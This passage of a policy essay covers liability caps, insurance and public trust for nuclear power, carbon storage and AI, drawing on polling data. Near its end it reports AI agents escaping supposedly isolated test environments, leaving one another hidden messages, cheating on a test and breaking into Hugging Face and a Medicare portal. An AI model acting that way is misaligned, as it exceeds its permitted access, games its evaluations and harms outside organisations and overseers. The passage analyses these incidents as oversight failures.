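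If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors share the excess. A careful company in Arizona would help pay for an accident in Pennsylvania, which gives it a reason to care how other companies run their plants. Reddy thinks this shared bill is partly why the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another.

The owners pay their shares only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The pool could raise about $2.3 billion a year, so raising the full amount would take more than six years. Once payouts pass 15% of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among claimants, presumably so that early claims don't use up money needed by people who fall ill later.

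After a severe release, nuclear plant owners must waive most of their legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. Neighbours need this because American property and liability insurance policies all exclude nuclear accidents.

If the harm exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. The Act sets out special procedures for that decision but does not specify where the money would come from.

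Small new reactors contribute less to the pool. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor, so its owner would owe at most $165.9 million, compared with up to $995.6 million for the owner of six large reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts stay outside the pool. In early 2025 the Congressional Research Service calculated that a proposed plant with six such reactors might need only $74 million of insurance, with the federal government paying any further damages up to $560 million. A small reactor can probably do less harm than a large one, but its developer is likely to have the shortest record for the public to judge.

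### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was about half of the $140 million of insurance available at the time, and less than 0.5% of the $16.3 billion available today. The NRC reports that the insurers had money ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any money they did not spend, and some did. Other claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has cost more than the site's own policy, so the shared payments remain untested.

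The 2011 Fukushima accident cost the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), far more than its indemnity contract covered. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) shows that by 23 July 2026 the company had received ¥188.9 billion for compensation under the contract, or 1.6% of the total, and about ¥11,552 billion in grants from a state-backed body.

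TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) lists ¥11.4 trillion of permanent compensation up to April 2025. Most of this, ¥7.4 trillion, went to businesses and for decontamination and other costs. The other ¥4.0 trillion went to individuals, including people who had left voluntarily. Required cover will therefore be much too low if it is based on a plausible loss from deaths and injuries alone.

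According to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), Japan's Board of Audit expects the state to recover its compensation funding for TEPCO in the 2050 financial year if the company meets its targets. If TEPCO's special payments and share price stay at recent levels, recovery will take until 2065. Other nuclear companies also contribute every year, much as American owners would, while taxpayers cover the interest on the state's borrowing. TEPCO's estimate of the compensation it will owe rose from ¥12.3 trillion in August 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion in March 2026, and the auditors expect it to rise further.

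The Japanese state now has a financial interest in the operator it supervises, having effectively nationalised TEPCO after the accident. The auditors' 2050 date assumes that the state can sell its TEPCO shares for an average of ¥1,500, but they averaged ¥615 in the 2025 financial year. The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026) reports that each reactor TEPCO restarts at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant should add ¥100 billion to its annual earnings. Because the government needs those earnings, it has a reason to want a quick restart even if its inspectors find problems. The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974 to avoid a similar conflict.

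Making managers personally liable would not have filled the gap either. In 2022 a court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the accident, far more than they could pay. According to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami.

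The American scheme also would not have fully covered a loss on this scale. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Three reactors released radioactive material there, and the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $500 million + (3 × $15.8 billion), or about $47.8 billion, roughly half of the reported damage. The full cost of Fukushima, including decommissioning and decontamination, is higher still. The Japanese government estimates it at ¥23.4 trillion, of which The Japan News says TEPCO should bear about ¥17 trillion.

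### Two readings of the liability cap

Supporters of Price-Anderson value the cap as part of a bargain that makes payment certain. Owners accept responsibility, give up most of their defences and pay for one another's accidents, and in return they know the most they can lose. Victims of an accident costing $10 billion would probably do better under this bargain than by making claims against a single bankrupt company. Opponents call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents.

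Critics can also treat the liability cap as evidence about safety. If the chance of a $90 billion accident is one in a million per reactor each year, the roughly $74 billion of losses above the cap has an expected cost of only $74,000 a year, a small fraction of what owners already pay for site insurance. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $7.4 million a year. Owners who believed the one-in-a-million estimate could accept full liability at little extra cost, so their refusal suggests that they doubt it.

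This inference is weaker than it looks, because a company may refuse even a very small chance of ruin with a low expected cost if its lenders and shareholders would object. An insurer that promised to pay the extra $74 billion would also need access to that much capital, however unlikely the claim. Abolishing the cap would not provide that capital. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but TEPCO still needed state support after the Fukushima accident.

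The cap does leave the risk that the public bears without a price. The premium for site insurance gives some indication of the risk, since $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover would pay for one total loss about every 455 years if the insurers had no expenses. But nobody charges the owners a premium for harm above the cap. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that limiting liability does not limit the harm itself. The government could keep the cap and charge owners a realistic fee for the part of the risk that the government would probably end up covering.

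Under another part of the Act, the public can be compensated even though the operator has little money at stake. The Department of Energy reimburses the contractors who run its nuclear sites for all of their liability, which is capped at $16.6 billion. The law therefore relies on fines and criminal penalties to keep these contractors careful.

### Whether cover changes public confidence

Direct evidence that liability cover raises public confidence is scarce. Rogers asked Americans about monitoring, emergency plans and payments to neighbours, but not about insurance. Lam and her colleagues asked people in Britain about the government's integrity and competence, but not about whether a nuclear operator could pay for an accident. Rayner and Cantor argued that people care how a society divides liability, but people could care about this without becoming more confident when cover increases.

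Learning about the compensation pool could raise or lower people's confidence. A resident who learns that $16.3 billion is available may feel safer, or she may wonder what sort of accident would need so much. She may also learn for the first time that her home insurance excludes such accidents. Researchers could separate these reactions by telling one group about the pool, a second about the pool and the cap on liability, and a third about neither, then comparing their answers. Until someone does this, the case for financial responsibility has to rest on compensation and prevention, which are good reasons for it whether or not the public notices.

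### Handing stored carbon to the state

With carbon storage, the duration of the liability is a bigger problem than its size. A company may pump carbon dioxide underground for 30 years, but the gas has to stay there for thousands, and no company can promise to exist that long.

Governments usually take over liability for carbon storage sites from the operators. *Environmental scan and issue awareness* (Leiss and Krewski, 2019), a survey of the main difficulties facing carbon storage, found that nearly all jurisdictions with rules on the subject provided for this transfer at a specified time after injection stops, for example 20 years. It quotes three usual conditions from the International Energy Agency: evidence that there is no significant risk of a leak, a minimum waiting period, and a payment by the operator towards looking after the site.

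A larger payment can fund monitoring for much longer. Suppose the operator pays $20 million, the fund earns 2% a year after inflation, and monitoring costs $1 million a year. The money will run out after about 26 years. A fund of $50 million would pay for monitoring indefinitely, but neither sum would cover a large leak.

The transfer of liability weakens the operator's reasons for care, since someone else will pay for a leak in year 60. The demand for evidence partly makes up for this, because a company that chose its site badly may never be able to hand the site over. The official who judges the evidence also has a reason to be strict, since he or she acts for the government, which will take on the liability. But a government eager to meet its climate targets may accept sites too easily, and taxpayers would discover the mistake long after the ministers and managers responsible had left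 their jobs.

### A nuclear model for AI

The damage from an AI accident could spread well beyond one valley, and the developer might be a young company that is still losing money. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed adapting the nuclear scheme to the developers of the most advanced models. The adapted scheme would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

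Liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Under strict liability, a hospital harmed by an AI system that shut down the power grid would not need to prove that the developer had been negligent. Under exclusive liability, the hospital could claim only from the developer, not from the power company that used the system. Exclusive liability avoids lawsuits over who was to blame and lets insurers concentrate their cover on one party, but it also removes a reason for the power company to be careful. Trout relied on research suggesting that users can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous. That is plausible when a system acts alone, but not when a user ignores clear warnings.

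The limit would be well above what developers could pay from their own assets. Trout thought a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably not make them more careful and would just make them do less. That is a weaker argument for a cap than he supposed, because doing less of an activity is an improvement if it isn't worth doing once the developer counts the harm it may cause.

Developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap. Trout's most original reason for this was the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bidder wins an auction by overestimating what the prize is worth. If five developers' estimates of the chance of a disaster range from 0.1% to 2%, the one with the lowest estimate will spend least on safety and may well release its model first. An insurer that puts the chance at 1% would charge this developer for a 1% risk before the release, regardless of the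 developer's own estimate.

### Insurers as private overseers

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to supervise them. Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can require customers to meet a safety standard before selling them a policy, audit them, charge careful ones less, and refuse claims from those who break the contract. Trout now works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says he finished the research before joining it and without its funding.

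Trout's main example is the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers sends its own engineers to inspect plants. A separate mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When a utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the company lost its chief executive and chief operating officer as a result. Trout also reports that insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while the latest government study at the time had estimated 1 in 20,000.

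His other cases include fire insurers who encouraged brick building in Philadelphia and car insurers who paid for crash ratings. After American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. These cases show that insurers have sometimes promoted safety, but not how much of the improvement they caused, since machines, medicine and regulation were changing too. In nuclear power, for example, the NRC was inspecting the same plants as the insurers.

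Trout was replying to an article in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubted that liability insurers would price AI cover to encourage companies to reduce their risks. Cyber insurance offers some support for their view. After a breach, lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This protects the insurer from claims, but the company learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout acknowledges this danger and wants disclosure laws and clearer liability to counter it.

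An insurer's private inspections also give the public little information to judge by. American Nuclear Insurers shares its inspection reports with policyholders, but a plant's neighbours can usually see only that it is insured. For AI, the public would learn more from a certificate of insurance if the insurer also had to publish the standard it applied and any serious failures to meet it.

### Missing data and correlated losses

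Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Reddy adds that nuclear insurers could study fairly stable reactor designs, while AI systems change quickly and fail in ways that engineers understand poorly. Trout replies that every new risk lacks a history, and that AI is easier to study than early reactors in one respect, because testers can cheaply attack a working system to look for faults. These tests can measure how often a model helps with a forbidden task, but they provide much less information about how often that help would lead to a disaster or what the disaster would cost.

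Cyber insurers have managed with incomplete information. They once relied on annual questionnaires but now scan customers' systems continuously, and they generally require certain precautions. Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely people use its products, would make reckless expansion more expensive. Such premiums would slow the riskiest activity but would not reward a developer for making a given model safer.

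Correlated losses are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will face more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If all the customers rely on the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in a hundred. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs to have 50 times as much money available.

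Trout concedes that pooling works badly for rare disasters like this. He thinks insurers would still be useful because, with so much of their own money at risk, they would have to model the danger and demand strong safeguards. But they could also leave the market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, insurers quickly restricted or withdrew cover for terrorism. Some large building projects stopped because lenders required such cover, and the federal government had to intervene.

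Some harms are too large for any fund to cover. Trout puts the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion, about a thousand times the Price-Anderson total. A pandemic that someone engineered with AI could cost as much, and money would not bring back the dead. Trout and Reddy both look to a government backstop for losses beyond what private insurers can bear. Taxpayers are already exposed to such losses, so an explicit backstop could at least charge developers for the coverage and attach conditions to it. But compensation is no help after a disaster that leaves few people to claim it. Only prevention protects against such a disaster, so a regulator would need the power to stop the activity even if the developer were fully insured.

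### Exclusions, new insurers and the law

By January 2026 some large insurers had started to exclude AI risks from their policies. Trout names four young companies competing to offer dedicated cover or to help other insurers price it: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (his employer), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Their customers are mostly businesses that want to buy an AI product but cannot judge whether it is reliable. A policy can reassure these buyers because someone else has examined the product and will pay if it fails. This commercial confidence does little for members of the public, who are not party to the contract.

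The largest developers had trouble buying enough insurance. Trout reports that insurers were reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits facing OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern harms far smaller than a catastrophe. Very large companies such as Google and Microsoft can insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive, which may set money aside for losses but is not independent enough to restrain its owner.

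Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual in which each paid premiums according to its risks and none controlled the board. If they refused, the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it jointly. A mutual would give every developer a stake in its rivals' safety, as the shared payments do for reactor owners. It would work less well if two or three companies dominated the industry, since they would supply most of the money and could probably dominate the board.

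No general scheme of strict liability for AI catastrophes had emerged by then. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 would have made developers' liability for certain catastrophic harms clearer, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report their safeguards and protects employees who raise concerns. The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of negligence, but it does not require them to hold insurance. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

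Elsewhere, victims mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can find a company negligent even when its whole industry behaves the same way. In 1932 a tugboat owner lost a case because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the owner was still liable because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that sank. An AI developer that skipped a cheap and well-known test could lose on similar reasoning. But the victim would first have to find out that the developer had skipped the test, and the developer usually holds the records that could show this.

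## What people think of AI, its developers and its regulators

Most polls on AI ask how people feel about the technology. Fewer ask whether people have confidence in the companies that develop it or the governments that regulate it, and polls rarely ask who should pay for the harm it causes. Journalists often report the answers to all these questions as "trust in AI", so the results make sense only when sorted by what the pollsters asked.

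### Acceptance of AI

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. It asked 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

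Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports, however, that concern among people under 30 continued to climb and reached 55% in 2026, a majority for the first time.

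Someone who is concerned about AI may still accept it, so questions about how fast it should develop come closer to measuring acceptance. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). By the time the results came out, leaders of some AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, so a person can answer "too fast" without opposing the technology.

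Very few Americans want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September, in which people generally wanted to slow AI development. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. It would be hard to do both unless China slowed down too. This mix of views resembles Britain's "reluctant acceptance" of nuclear power.

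Some of the reluctance is about jobs rather than accidents. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A competent, fully insured and closely inspected developer could still put people out of work, so greater confidence in developers and regulators would do little to reassure a truck driver who expects a computer to replace him.

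Opinion outside the United States is more favourable. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, reports that 59% of them thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, by two points to 52%. The two figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents held both views.

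### Use and concern

The European Union's argument for regulating AI treats acceptance as adoption, and by that measure acceptance is growing. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Stanford HAI reports that 58% of employees used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly in 2025, and that this share is still growing. The survey was online, so it probably included too many educated city-dwellers in poorer countries. In the United States, 31% of adults told Pew in 2025 that they interacted with AI at least several times a day.

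People who use AI more also tend to think better of the companies that make it. YouGov found in autumn 2026 that 59% of people in Britain had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that the figure was 76% among people who never used AI, 52% among weekly users and 34% among daily users. Daily users were the only group with more favourable opinions than unfavourable ones.

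YouGov's poll cannot confirm TechRadar's conclusion that experience is likely to change people's minds. People who already dislike AI companies have a reason to avoid their products, and 69% of those who had tried AI and given it up had an unfavourable opinion. To separate the two explanations, YouGov would have to question the same people before and after they started using AI.

Pew's surveys of young Americans give reason to doubt that familiarity with AI brings acceptance. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 points between 2022 and 2025, to 62%, the highest of any age group. Their concern about AI also rose over that period. Hearing about AI is not the same as using it, but these results are some evidence against the view that the public only needs more information.

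### Confidence in developers

Pew's survey of American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 came closest to measuring confidence in developers. It asked how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% had little or none. The word "responsibly" covers both skill and motives, so a respondent who trusts the companies' skill but not their motives has to give a single answer about both.

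A later Pew question was only about motives. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 33% of American adults had confidence that the leaders of technology companies would act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence, and 29% had a fair amount (*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds*, 2026). Pew calls this confidence, but the question measures trust in the narrow sense, and it covers technology companies generally.

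CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine AI leaders to handle AI responsibly. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports that 81% distrusted Alex Karp of Palantir, the highest figure, and 65% distrusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the lowest. About 75% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and about 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. These leaders run very different companies, so a range of only 16 points suggests that many respondents were judging the industry as a whole, much as Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents seemed to judge the government.

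Some questions about trust in AI leaders do not specify what the leaders are being trusted to do. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of "major AI companies". One respondent might think of the leaders' honesty in interviews and another of whether their products are safe, and the pollster could not tell which each had in mind.

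An unfavourable opinion of a company is poor evidence that people will refuse its products. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that 59% of Britons dislike AI companies, compared with 54% who dislike energy utilities and 52% who dislike arms manufacturers. Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Britons continue to buy electricity from companies they dislike, often because they have no real alternative.

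The public relations firm Edelman publishes an annual international survey called the Trust Barometer. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported that trust in technology companies fell three percentage points in a year. Trust in almost every other kind of institution fell too, so AI probably does not explain much of the drop. American trust in technology companies was about 30 points below Chinese trust, and the gap was wider for AI companies. Jones links China's high score to its tight control of information. If that is right, some of the trust may exist because people hear little about what goes wrong.

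In 2026 Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He doubted a publicity campaign would help and said one of the few ways to gain trust was "actually curing cancer", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). A cure would probably raise acceptance, because it would be strong evidence that AI is useful and its developers are capable, but it would not show that a developer was careful with dangerous systems or could pay for the damage from a disaster.

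### Confidence in regulators

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports whether people in 25 countries trust the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 of the countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to IT-Online, and surveyed Americans separately. Pew Research Center (2026) then put the question to 13,696 adults in 12 other countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. The table gives the median, which is the result for the middle country when all are ranked.

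| Trusted to regulate AI effectively | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The two rounds in the table covered different countries, so the large fall in trust in Europe and the large rise in trust in China could have appeared even if opinion had stayed the same everywhere. The first round included nine members of the European Union, as well as Japan, where only 7% trusted China. The second included no EU members. Most of its countries were middle-income, among them Bangladesh, Pakistan, Ghana and Peru, and people in such countries tend to view China more favourably.

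People often trust their own government more than these foreign ones. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that in the 2025 round, 55% of respondents trusted their own country to regulate AI. In 2026, about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh did, but only about four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

Few respondents in Turkey or Greece are likely to have examined how the United States or the EU supervises AI companies, so their answers may reflect their views on foreign policy more than on regulation. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied with feelings about AI. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. This fits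 the associationist model, in which a general attitude influences every answer, although people who trust their regulators may also be more excited because they feel protected.

Wording also makes a large difference. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in its 30 countries. That March, Pew found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Opinion can't have changed that much within a few weeks. Respondents may think of the politicians in office when asked about the "government" and of the country when asked about "the United States". The two pollsters also recruit their respondents differently.

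In February 2026, Pew used a third wording, asking how much confidence people had in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively". The Next Web reports that 67% had little or no confidence. Democrats were now more sceptical than Republicans, which Pew described as a shift. Party loyalty may therefore distort these ratings, as it probably did in the British survey on nuclear safety.

### Demand for regulation and doubt about regulators

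Many Americans want more federal regulation of AI but distrust Congress to regulate it responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 58% of 1,566 registered voters favoured more federal regulation and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. At least 41% must therefore have held both views (58 + 83 − 100). The polling firm co/efficient surveyed the voters by text message and landline between 2 and 4 May 2026.

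Veleonis advises business leaders on public opinion and gains when they believe they have a problem with it, so this result needs checking against other sources. Researchers with less at stake found the same contrast. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that majorities across party lines thought the government had not done enough to regulate AI. That finding and the 67% who told Pew they had little or no confidence in government regulation are good evidence that the contrast is real.

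The size of the demand for regulation is less certain. Navigator Research, which also publishes advice on political messaging, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. The Civic Health and Institutions Project, which surveyed all 50 states in 2025, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. In that survey, 41% chose "not far enough", 27% chose "too far", and about a third were not sure. Demand looks smaller when people can easily say that they don't know, but the second survey also asked people to predict what the government would do, not to say what they wanted.

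People can doubt an institution and still consistently want more from it. For example, a resident who thinks the fire brigade is too slow may want it to have more fire engines. She would be inconsistent only if she thought the brigade could never improve, and even then she might want someone else to put out fires.

Many people seem to want someone outside the government and the industry to regulate AI. Navigator found that Americans trusted independent experts most. In the CNBC survey of young adults, 40% wanted the federal government to make the rules, 36% wanted an independent body of experts, and 8% wanted no regulation. But Congress would have to create an independent body and give it power over companies. People who distrust Congress would then have to decide whether the experts were as independent as they claimed.

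People also want regulation to achieve things that a safety regulator could not. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize both human control of AI and the protection of workers. An inspector can test whether engineers are able to shut a system down, but protecting workers is a matter for taxes, training and employment law. A regulator that fully succeeded in keeping AI under human control could therefore still disappoint people who mainly wanted workers protected.

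### Opposition to data centres

AI itself has no host community, but its data centres need land, electricity and often water, and local people can try to keep them out. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, residents formed campaigns against data centres across the United States in 2026, and an Annenberg centre poll found that more than 60% of Americans opposed building AI facilities in their area. The campaigns show that some people care enough to act. Some local governments have begun to restrict development, according to *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel that does not give a number.

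Campaigners usually complain that data centres raise household electricity bills, use huge amounts of water and provide few lasting jobs. In the Veleonis survey, half of voters named electricity, water or other environmental problems. A developer can answer some of these objections by paying for its own power supply or using less water. A town might then accept the project without thinking any better of AI.

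A third of the voters in that survey would oppose a nearby project regardless of the details. Some of them may fear AI, and others may dislike any very large building near their homes. People worried about AI might also attend planning meetings because there are no local meetings about AI models themselves. Stopping one data centre protects the local water supply but does little to reduce their fear of AI, since the company can train the same model in another county.

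Pollsters could separate these motives by asking half of their respondents about a data centre for AI and the other half about one that stores hospital records but is the same size and uses as much power and water. If opposition was much higher in the first group, AI itself was part of the reason. Equally high opposition in both groups would mean that people were objecting to the data centre itself. Until someone does this, officials should not treat every blocked data centre as evidence of opposition to AI, or assume that cheaper electricity would satisfy every opponent.

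### What would reassure people in Britain

The British government commissioned research on how to explain AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling people the result. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes online focus groups with 35 people from across the United Kingdom. Each person attended two sessions, a week apart, and the groups discussed facial recognition for unlocking phones, AI in healthcare, AI that designs lesson plans, and driverless cars.

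Participants cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise and did not believe developers could assess their own products, because developers want to make a profit. Many were doubtful about the phrase "trusted third party", because it did not make clear who the third party was or whether it was a business. Most liked certification, which reminded them of the British Lion mark on eggs and the financial regulator's approval of a loan company. They did not want to know how the certifiers worked.

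This gives some empirical support to Knowles and Richards's case for an expert authority. But assurance had limits. Nobody needed it for unlocking a phone, which people already did without thinking about it. It was often not enough for driverless cars, which many participants wanted to see other people use safely first. Some also objected to a use of AI itself, for example because it might replace a face-to-face appointment with a doctor, and test results would not resolve that objection.

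The researchers also tested how reassuring particular terms were:

- Most reassuring: safety testing, validation, risk assessment and legally compliant.
- Moderately reassuring: performance testing, impact assessment and audit.
- Least reassuring: formal verification, bias audit, compliance audit and conformity assessment.

These ratings measure how a term sounds, so an effective check can get a low rating. Participants found "formal verification" vague, but it means using mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, which can be stronger evidence than a test that covers only some situations. They liked "validation" partly because it sounded official and its description mentioned an independent check. A company that chose its checks by these ratings might reassure more people but learn less about its product.

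The report advised the government to promote "the 'who' rather than the 'what'". That is sensible if the certifier is independent and competent, since few people have time to study its methods, but otherwise it would help a weak certifier win confidence it had not earned. The study's sample of 35 people is also too small to represent a country, and the groups met before the sharp debates of 2026. The study is still useful because it recorded the reasons people gave, which polls rarely collect.

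### The missing question about payment

Pollsters have examined financial responsibility less than any other component of confidence. Stanford's *AI Index* brings together several large surveys, but its sections on trust and regulation include no question about who should pay when AI causes harm. Two women in the British focus groups came close to the subject. One asked, "Who is accountable when it goes wrong?" The other found legal compliance reassuring because "we have the back-up of the law if things go wrong". Her confidence would be justified only if victims could prove their case and the company had enough money to pay them.

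A good survey would put separate questions to the same people, for example:

- "Would you accept the use of this AI system in your local hospital?"
- "Are you confident that the developer could shut the system down if it started to cause harm?"
- "Are you confident that the regulator would order it to do so, even if the company objected?"
- "If the system caused $10 billion of damage, who should pay: the developer, the hospital or taxpayers?"
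- "Are you confident that the developer could pay its share?"

Pollsters should ask separately whether the developer should pay and whether it could, because someone may be sure of the first and have no idea about the second. They should also offer "don't know" as an answer and report how many people choose it. It would be reasonable for many to do so if they have never seen a developer's accounts or insurance policy, and publishing those would help them more than an advertising campaign.

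## Whether AI developers and regulators give grounds for confidence

Most Americans lack confidence in AI companies and in the government's ability to regulate them. Whether they are right depends on what the companies and regulators have done. Unusually good evidence of this came in 2026, when agents belonging to several AI laboratories entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software and sometimes the internet, with little human supervision.

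### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find security weaknesses and thought it had isolated them from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, and from about 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. The company admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving one another messages without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the security team repaired an outage the agents had caused.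 Those leading the repair did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May, and the tests resumed.

Nuclear companies have made the same mistake. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, engineers at the reactor's manufacturer knew about a similar failure at a plant in Ohio, but nobody adequately warned the operators in Pennsylvania. In both cases, part of the organisation had the information it needed to prevent the accident. A competent developer therefore needs people who can spot problems and a way to get their warnings to someone with the authority to stop work.

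OpenAI was poor at detecting its agents' attack on Hugging Face but quick to admit responsibility once it knew. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the company's role on 21 July.

Other developers had similar failures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches involved three organisations and dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest one. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing.

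### The Medicare portal

A smaller breach in Australia shows more clearly how a developer treats the people its agents affect. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. In November a minister released almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct most of the timeline.

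| Event | Date in Australia | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
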